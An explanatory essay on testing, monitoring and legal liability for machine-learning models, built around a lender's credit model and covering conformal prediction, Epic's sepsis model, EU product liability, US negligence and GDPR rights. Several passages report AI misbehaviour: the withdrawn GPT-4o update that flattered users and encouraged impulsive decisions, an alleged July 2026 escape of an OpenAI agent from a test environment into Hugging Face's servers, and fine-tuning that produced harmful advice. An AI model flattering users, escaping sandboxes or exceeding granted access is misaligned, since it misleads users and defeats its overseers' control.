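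With $p = 12\%$ and $\Gamma = 2$, the range is 6.4% to 21.4%. The lender's cut-off of 10% falls inside this range, and more data on approved loans would not narrow it. The limit $\Gamma$ has to come from outside knowledge.

Mansouri applied the idea to 390,644 applications to LendingClub, of which only 53,367 had a known outcome. Counting the refused applicants changed which of three models seemed to have the smallest errors in its worst 5% of cases. That result is uncertain because 180,903 applicants had credit scores in a range where LendingClub had approved nobody. In a separate test, Mansouri hid known loan outcomes, then restored about 16% of them. Choosing the cases that mattered most to the result removed 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% for a random choice. A lender with a limited budget could use this method to choose which of other lenders' records to buy.

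### Abstention and conformal prediction

The lender already makes the model abstain when too few past borrowers resemble the applicant. It can also make the model abstain when an answer is too likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes Chow's rule, which assigns a fixed cost to abstaining. If a wrong answer costs the lender 1,000 and a review costs 50, it should refer anyone for whom the model's likelier answer has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. For the nurse, the likelier answer is "repays", with a 12% chance of being wrong, so a loan officer would decide. However, the rule depends on the model's percentages being accurate, and the nurse's 12% may be far too high.

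Conformal prediction doesn't need accurate percentages. It returns a set of outcomes that remain possible and controls how often the set leaves out the true one. The lender could use it as follows:

1. Set aside 999 past loans with known outcomes that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score for how unusual its predicted risk was, given its outcome. For a borrower who repaid, the score is the share of repayers in a separate reference group with a lower predicted risk. For a defaulter, it is the share of defaulters in that group with a higher predicted risk.
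3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new applicant, calculate the score for each outcome, and keep every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.
5. Refer the applicant to a loan officer if both outcomes remain, or neither.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.90. The nurse's predicted risk of 12% is higher than that of 85% of repayers, so "repays" scores 0.85. Half of the defaulters had a predicted risk above 12%, so "defaults" scores 0.50. Both scores are below the cut-off, so both outcomes remain possible and a loan officer decides.

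For $n$ calibration cases and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is $1{,}000 \times 0.9 = 900$. The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new application, $Y_{n+1}$ its true outcome and $C$ the set of outcomes that remain. It requires the 999 calibration cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is within the cut-off if its rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%, and ties can only raise this.

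The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over applicants. With any one sample of 999 cases, the true figure will usually be between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, it could easily be from 83% to 95%. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this kind of instability.

The guarantee also does not give the error rate of the single answers. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) points out that a set containing both outcomes is always right, so this error rate has to be calculated separately. The table shows invented results for 1,000 applicants who resemble the calibration cases.

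| Outcomes that remain | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "repays" | 276 | 268 | 8 |
| Both | 600 | 560 | 40 |
| Only "defaults" | 124 | 92 | 32 |

The set contains the true outcome for 900 of the 1,000 people, as guaranteed. But all 100 errors are among the 400 people whose set contains a single outcome, so the error rate for that group is 25%. Of the 124 people whose set contains only "defaults", 92 would repay, so the lender shouldn't refuse them automatically. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this problem by using one threshold to decide which cases to answer and another to decide how many outcomes to keep. The guarantee then applies to the answered cases.

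The lender has a more basic problem if its calibration cases are all approved loans. New applicants include people it would have refused, so they are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the argument about ranks no longer holds. The effect can be large. At Monedo, 61% of the people approved normally repaid, compared with only 34% of those approved at random.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) corrects for this kind of selection by weighting each calibration case according to how likely the old policy was to produce it. If the lender randomly approves 3% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, each of those loans can represent about 33 such applicants. But if it refuses everyone above 10%, it has no loans from that group to weight. The lender therefore needs the random approvals for the guarantee as well as for measuring errors.

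Even a valid guarantee holds only on average. If the method were wrong about all 20 of the year's applicants like the nurse, the overall figure would fall by only 0.04 percentage points. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about the data. The method may also be wrong more often than average about people the lender selects because of their score (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

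The lender can calibrate separately for a group if it has enough past cases. It has only about eight held-out borrowers like the nurse, and with eight scores the formula requires the ninth smallest, which does not exist. The method therefore never rules out either outcome for this group, and a loan officer decides every case, which seems right given so little evidence.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

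A program can also raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. Many such alarms use the model's uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested them on 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed without an alarm. On average, the alarms missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. For a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, they missed over 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

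Suppose 500 of the lender's 50,000 applicants are unfamiliar, and an alarm flags 40% of them and 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 200 applicants, wrongly flag 2,475, and miss the other 300 unfamiliar applicants.

Li and colleagues argue that these methods measure the wrong thing. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a dog, because it never had to learn what separates animals from aeroplanes. It may also be uncertain about a familiar photograph that contains two objects. Other methods measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data, but they can fail for the same reason. When the researchers trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a common distance measure detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

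Comparing the predictions of retrained copies doesn't solve this either, because they become more alike as the training data grow, even on unfamiliar inputs. Training a model to be uncertain about a collection of odd images improved detection on most tests, but made the model over 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar images.

Alarms can look much better on standard tests. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several still have high AUCs on a common collection of small images, though they can't distinguish between kinds of unfamiliar input. But *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best alarm depends on the subject of the images and the underlying model, so the lender should test an alarm on its own unusual applicants before relying on it. An alarm based on uncertainty might miss the nurse, because the model may treat her like any other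 person with a short file. The lender would still send her to a loan officer based on its count of similar past borrowers, as Yousefzadeh and Cao recommend when a model extrapolates.

### Releasing a model in stages

Some faults appear only in use, so the lender should release a new model gradually. In silent running, the new model scores every application while the old system still makes the decisions. When the new model would refuse someone the old system approves, the lender eventually learns whether that person repays, and so whether the refusal would have been a mistake. The lender can't check the new model's approvals of people the old system refuses, because those people get no loan to repay.

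The next stage can expose those. The lender lets the new model decide a random 5% of applications, then 25%, and compares its results with the old system's. Waiting 24 months at each step is impractical, so the lender has to rely on early signs such as payments missed in the first three months.

After release, drift checks compare current cases with the training data. Lenders often use the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands and calculate

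$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i) \ln \frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the share of past borrowers in band $i$ and $a_i$ the share of current applicants. If the share with less than two years of credit history doubles from 10% to 20%, the index is about 0.08. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, so the lender could miss a doubling in the very group its model handles badly. The index also says nothing about whether people with the same details have become more or less likely to default. Only outcomes can show that.

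Complaints are one of the few ways to discover a wrongful refusal. If a nurse complains that a lender ignored her ten years abroad, the developer can look for other applicants with the same history. The number of complaints is a poor measure of the error rate, because most people don't know why a lender refused them. The lender also needs to keep the old model ready and decide, before releasing the new one, which results would make it switch back.

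### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

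According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the difference came largely from how Epic defined the target. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that target by detecting sepsis that clinicians already suspect. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that matters less to hospitals and patients.

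One hospital's result doesn't show how well a model will work elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the Epic sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients.

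In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals could adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They kept the old model running silently to compare both on the same patients. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84.

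Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across health systems, so a threshold that suits one could be badly wrong for another. More than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study revealed a fault in it.

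### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o much faster. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update did well in prepared tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

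The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault, since people often approve of answers that agree with them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, so training and the trial both favoured answers that users liked. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to sometimes add a test phase for volunteers. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to the update, but it wouldn't have revealed the fault sooner unless OpenAI had also measured something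 other than approval.

### Whether referral to a person helps

The expert testers noticed something that did not show up in the measurements, which is the best argument for involving people. Referral helps if the reviewer can get information the model didn't have. A loan officer, for example, can phone the nurse and ask about her years abroad. But if the lender refers 60% of its applicants, as in the conformal example, its officers will have 30,000 cases a year to review. At 15 minutes each, that is 7,500 hours, or the work of four or five full-time officers, and 15 minutes may be too short to learn anything new.

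The benefit of human review also depends on how often reviewers defer to the model. Suppose the model is wrong about 200 of 1,000 referred applicants. An officer working alone would correct 150 of these errors but get 80 of the other 800 applicants wrong, making 130 errors in all. If the officer defers to the model in half of their disagreements, the total is 165. If the officer always defers, the total is 200, the same as without the reviews the lender is paying for.

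Nobody can assume in advance how often people will defer to a model. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that researchers still lack a clear account of how prediction sets affect people's decisions, compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. The best way for a person to use such a set is also undefined. An officer who learns that both outcomes remain possible for the nurse may investigate further or rely on the 12%.

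The lender can measure how much officers defer to the score by using old files from loans it approved at random, because it knows how those loans turned out. It shows some officers a file with a predicted risk of 4% and others the same file with a predicted risk of 12%. If the first group approves the loan far more often, the officers are following the score, and the lender can use the known outcomes to check whether their own judgement would have been better. Officers may defer less if they are asked to write down an estimate before they see the score.

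Deference can also distort later checks of the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could have made its own prediction look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which makes a large effect less likely. If the lender's officers refuse people because of a high score, those people never get the chance to repay, so the score's mistakes about them stay hidden.

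## What the law lets injured people and contract partners expect

Testing and monitoring miss some faults, so an output that nobody anticipated may injure someone or commit a company to a bad contract. Whether anyone then has a legal claim often depends on what somebody could have expected. EU product law, US negligence law and a United Nations model law on contracts each contain a test based on expectation, although no legal doctrine is called "expected outcome".

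| Law | Whose expectation counts | As of when | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | The public's | The day the product goes on the market or, if its maker keeps control of it, the day that control ends | The injured person, with the help of several presumptions |
| US negligence | That of a reasonable person in the defendant's position | When the defendant acted | The injured person |
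| UN model law on contracts | That of the party using the system, along with what the other party knew or should have known about it | When the system acts | National law decides |

### Product safety in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers pay for damage that a defective product causes, even if they were not careless. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The injured person need not have bought or used the product, so a patient can claim for harm caused by a fault in a hospital's software.

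Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. According to the preamble, this means what the public at large is entitled to expect, so neither the manufacturer's specification nor the injured person's hopes determine whether a product is defective. A court must weigh all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, which uses are reasonably foreseeable, and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

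Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that warns of sepsis. Like Epic's first version, it seems to perform well partly because it detects cases clinicians already suspect. The model misses a patient whom nobody suspected of having sepsis, and her treatment starts too late. One missed case does not make the model defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a perfect warning system. But if the company advertised an AUC of 0.80 and the hospital measures 0.63, the advertising counts against the company. Under Article 7, courts must also consider any failure of a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage.

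If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, the court judges whether the product was defective as of the day that control ended. Even the ability to supply updates counts as control. A company that sends hospitals a new version every month therefore can't defend itself by showing that the original was safe. It is also responsible for a defect that arises because it failed to supply a necessary safety update. A model is not defective merely because a better one has become available.

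A business that fine-tunes someone else's model may become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the model outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the model's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates, changes or increases a hazard. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of insecure code made it give harmful advice on other subjects, which suggests that even modest fine-tuning could meet this test.

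The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and few patients could do so without the company's records. Article 9 therefore requires the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets. The evidence could include test results, monitoring data and the expected outcomes that the developers wrote down. The court can also make the company present it in a form that is easy to understand.

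Article 10 also requires the court to presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Another presumption, likely to matter more for machine learning, applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. For the sepsis patient, the link may be harder to show, since an earlier alert would have helped her only if staff had acted on it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

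### When a company could have run a test and did not

Article 11 gives the company a defence if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The word "objective" means that the company's own ignorance is no excuse. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that, under the similar defence in the 1985 directive, courts must consider the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation, and not just the usual practice in an industry.

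This defence is therefore much weaker if the company never ran an available test. Researchers in Michigan published their check of Epic's model in 2021. A company that launches a sepsis model in 2027 can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the same fault, since it only had to repeat that check. Calling the model inscrutable would not help, because the check needs only scores and patient records. If the company still controls the model, Article 11 also refers to knowledge during the period of control, so a test published after the launch may count.

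The defence is more plausible if the best available methods would have missed the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, found that no auditing tool helped much with the models that were hardest to audit. The right outcome is less clear when a known method could find the fault only at an absurd cost, as with a very rare failure that might take tens of millions of tests to find. Article 11 makes no exception for expense, although a model that fails so rarely might not be defective. Member states can withhold the defence in some circumstances.

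### What the directive leaves out, and when it starts

None of this is likely to help the nurse. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It also covers financial losses that result from such damage, but not a refused loan alone. The type of loss is the main obstacle, since the lender would count as a manufacturer under a definition that includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If the refusal led to a diagnosed depression, the nurse could point to damage that the directive covers, but she would still have to persuade a court that the credit model was unsafe. Her rights over automated decisions, which come from other laws, are more promising.

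People who lose money through an AI agent have the same difficulty. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses an agent causes. It also notes that, under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for lost money.

The directive applies to products first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country misses that deadline, people there may have to rely on the older national law for a while, because an injured person generally can't sue a company under a directive alone.

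Each country's own law still governs claims based on carelessness. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, then withdrew it. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

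### Negligence in the United States

Negligence, the most widely available claim for personal injury in the United States, requires the injured person to show that the defendant was careless. A judge first decides whether the defendant owed that person a duty of care. A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached the duty and whether the injury was closely enough connected to the breach, a requirement called proximate cause. Each of these decisions can depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

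*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) considers people, such as doctors, who use a model to help them make decisions. Suppose a model suggests a rare diagnosis the doctor had not considered. The hospital bought the model because it finds patterns that doctors can't see, so the doctor can't tell whether the suggestion is an insight or a mistake. If the doctor follows a mistaken suggestion and the patient is injured, being more careful at that moment would not have prevented the injury.

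If the model makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, the doctor's decision to use it may well be reasonable. Selbst argues that a court cannot then call the doctor unreasonable for missing an error that no human could detect. Making the doctor pay anyway would be strict liability, which means liability without fault. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to choose that for every AI error, and without it the patient would get nothing.

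In an invented example, doctors working alone injure 50 of 1,000 patients by misdiagnosing them. Twenty of those mistakes are careless, so those 20 patients can recover damages. With the model's help, the doctors misdiagnose and injure only 30 patients, but none of the 30 can recover damages because every mistake results from an error in the model that nobody could have spotted.

Selbst compares a medical model's wrong diagnosis to a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Nobody predicted the move, which was so strange that one expert took it for a mistake, but it was predictable that AlphaGo would play Go. A bomb threat to avoid losing would have been a different kind of surprise. Similarly, a doctor can't foresee which of the model's diagnoses will be wrong, but existing law would probably treat the type of harm, the risk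 and the victim as foreseeable. Selbst regards this inability to foresee the specific error as a new kind of unforeseeability, which doesn't fit current doctrine but could defeat claims in practice.

Doctors can, however, catch an error if they can see the model's reason and know that it makes no medical sense, as when a model links asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia. They can also learn about a model by working with it over time, as staff in Duke University's hospitals did when they developed new intuitions about a sepsis model. Once such knowledge is common, ignoring it could be negligent.

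Staff also have limited attention and may start to ignore alerts when they receive more than twenty for each real case of sepsis, as with Epic's second version. A court could demand extraordinary vigilance, which would make staff liable for lapses that nearly everyone has, or it could accept ordinary vigilance and leave more patients without compensation. Selbst thinks either approach is defensible.

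In 2020 Selbst considered wholly unexpected types of harm unrealistic, because each model did one job and its output usually passed through a person before it affected the world. That assumption no longer holds for AI agents, which carry out tasks largely on their own. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes how an OpenAI system escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's servers. This incident is closer to the bomb threat than to the strange move.

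### Judging foreseeability by category of harm

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) discusses lawsuits against developers by people injured by autonomous agents. Abungu argues that a model's opacity and independence result from the developer's choices. A developer who picks a huge neural network over a small decision tree gains accuracy but loses the ability to explain the results. A developer who uses reinforcement learning specifies a reward and lets the model find its own way to obtain it. Abungu considers it unfair to let developers use this unpredictability as an excuse, because they accept it for the sake of performance.

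US courts have sometimes reasoned similarly about missing evidence, and Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) as an example. A man and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw it happen. California's Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its failings had not caused the deaths, since a lifeguard would also have been a witness.

Abungu's main proposal is that judges decide whether a developer owed a duty of care by asking only whether the harm belongs to a broad category. Some state courts presume that a duty exists. Others, including New York's, first examine whether the defendant could have foreseen harm in the particular circumstances, and a judge may end the case before a jury hears it. In Abungu's example, an agent that schedules a hospital's operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues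 that nobody could have foreseen this interaction between the agent and the hospital's data. Under the proposal, the case would go to a jury because the death belongs to the category of personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the defendant's agent. The jury would then consider breach and proximate cause, and the developer could still win on either.

Critics can reply that opacity isn't much of a choice if nobody knows how to build a transparent model that does the same work. Abungu answers that developers who go ahead despite known risks are still choosing. This answer is strong against the lender, which could replace its 800 decision trees with a logistic regression, but weaker for a general-purpose agent, where the only alternative may be not to build it. In that case, the argument is about who should pay for the harm a risky product does, and it would support strict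 liability just as well.

Developers might also point out that they spend heavily on interpretability and that the whole industry uses similar methods. Abungu regards the spending as secondary to the pursuit of performance, and notes that courts can find a practice careless even if the entire industry follows it. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, two legal scholars, object more generally to removing foreseeability from duty, because people can't take precautions against a harm they can't foresee. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability later, and that a wider duty may encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models. The proposal covers only personal injury by autonomous agents, which addresses the fear that liability will discourage useful inventions.

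Abungu's proposal would bring more cases before a jury, but the jury would still have to decide what the defendant should have done differently, which is the question that troubles Selbst. It is easier to answer for developers than for doctors, because developers can test a model before anyone relies on it. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) provides a well-known way to weigh such a precaution. Leaving it out is careless if

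$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of an injury that it would have prevented, and $L$ the size of the loss. If a $40,000 audit would have removed a 1% chance of a $10 million injury, the expected loss is $100,000, so skipping the audit looks careless. The price of a test therefore matters in negligence, whereas the EU's defence does not mention it.

### What US courts have decided so far

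In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. On negligence, it accepted her allegation that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk of harm, which describes the risk in general terms, much as Abungu does. It also let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Abungu cites the case as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI systems as products.

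The ruling is limited evidence of how a court would finally decide, because at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a valid claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

State governments have sued on other grounds. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. The state alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators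 about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. California wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation.

These are allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. Florida's Attorney General has brought a similar case, and alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* that the company put speed to market ahead of safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. In both cases, the expectations at issue come partly from what OpenAI told the public.

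If a victim of a similar attack sued for negligence, a record of earlier incidents could make the model's opacity almost irrelevant. A company that has lost control of its agents dozens of times would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen it happening again, even if it can't explain any of the incidents. The victim would have to show that those incidents happened before the attack.

### Contracts that software makes

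Companies also use automated systems to make contracts, and may want to get out of a contract they did not expect. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the United Nations commission for trade law, offers rules that have force only in states that adopt them.

Article 7 attributes each action of an automated system to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if another company runs it and the user doesn't know what it is doing. An unexpected result is not a sufficient reason to deny the attribution. So if the lender's language model sends an applicant an offer, the offer is the lender's.

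Article 8 limits the consequences. The drafters made it optional because some of them thought existing contract law was enough and feared that a special rule would interfere with it. Under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on the action if two conditions hold:

1. The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

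Under the official guide, courts should decide the first condition by what the user could reasonably have expected when the system acted, given the type of transaction and the usual practice between the parties. The user's surprise alone is not enough. The second condition is met if the other party knew, or if a reasonable person in the same situation would have known. Article 8 applies to a system that works as designed as well as to programming errors and outside interference, but not to a person's typing mistakes. It does not settle who has to prove the conditions, and the parties can agree on different rules.

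### Quoine v. B2C2

A dispute from Singapore shows how much can depend on which legal test a court applies. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, and B2C2 traded there through an automated program. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine caused its system to stop receiving prices from other exchanges, and few offers remained on the platform. The system then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought the currency ether for them at the best price available.

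B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the program had too little market data. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin. The program used the fallback price, and B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine discovered this the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 on this claim by four judges to one. The platform's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded. The majority decided that when a program is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, a court should look at what the programmer knew and believed from when the program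 was written until the trade. The programmer had foreseen that the fallback price might apply, but had not set it to exploit anyone's mistake. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades, and that this kind of mistake was not enough to undo the trades.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. A reasonable trader who saw a price about 250 times the normal one would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

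If Article 8 had been in force, the forced purchases would have been attributed to the two customers, either because they had accepted the platform's rules or because they were using its system to trade. People who trade with borrowed money have to expect forced purchases and sometimes a poor price, but they could hardly expect one 250 times too high. The first condition therefore probably holds.

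The second is less certain, because Article 8 does not explain what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would be doing. A trader watching the screen would have known that the customers did not expect such a price, but one who had left the program running overnight would not. A court could avoid this question by asking what the programmer should have realised when choosing the fallback price. Almost nobody would knowingly pay 10 bitcoin for one ether, so any sale at that price was likely to be a mistake. On that reading B2C2 would lose, even though the majority in Singapore found that the programmer had no such mistake in mind, because Article 8 covers what a party ought to have known.

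B2C2 would still have a strong reply, because the parties can exclude Article 8 by agreement and a court might read the term that made trades irreversible as doing so. The guide mentions platforms whose rules reverse erroneous trades, and such a rule might have prevented the lawsuit against Quoine. Article 8 also governs only the relationship between B2C2 and the two customers, so Quoine, as the platform's operator, would still have needed its own right to reverse the trades.

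Article 8 would help the lender only with glaring errors. Suppose its language model offers an approved applicant a loan at 0.7% interest when the lender meant 7%. If every other lender charges at least 6%, the applicant should probably realise something is wrong. If the model offers 6.7%, she has no reason to suspect a mistake and can rely on the offer. Even with the 0.7% offer, the lender might not meet the first condition. Language models sometimes state false figures, and if the lender's own tests had shown its model doing so, the lender could reasonably have expected it to happen again.

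## What people judged by a model can demand

The lender's refusal did not physically injure the nurse, so product liability law probably won't help her. She wants to know the reason for the decision and to have somebody reconsider it. In Europe, her main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. In the United States, they come mostly from credit laws.

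### Access and automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the personal data the lender holds about her, normally free and within a month. If the lender made an automated decision about her, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's likely consequences.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. A company can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

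The lender automatically refuses everyone above 10%, so Article 22 covers the nurse. The lender would probably argue that it needs automated decisions to make loan contracts, but that need is doubtful when a loan officer could have decided instead. She has no right to the loan itself, but even if the lender's argument succeeds, she can ask for an officer to review her case and can tell the officer about her years abroad. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, though officers who have that authority may still defer to the score.

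### When a score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies. An agency could then claim it decided nothing, and the lender could claim not to know how the score worked. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (C-634/21).

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general. It would not reveal which data it had used or how much weight each item carried, because it treated those details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

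The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the probability that somebody will meet their payments is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the result when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise people could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not owe them one and the bank usually would not have one.

If the lender had bought the nurse's 12% from an agency and a loan officer had signed the refusal, her rights would depend on how often officers refuse applicants above the cut-off. If they refuse 990 of every 1,000, the agency has almost certainly made an automated decision, and she can demand an explanation from it. It is unclear whether the same is true at 600, because the Court set no threshold and, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score there almost always led to refusal.

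### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak.

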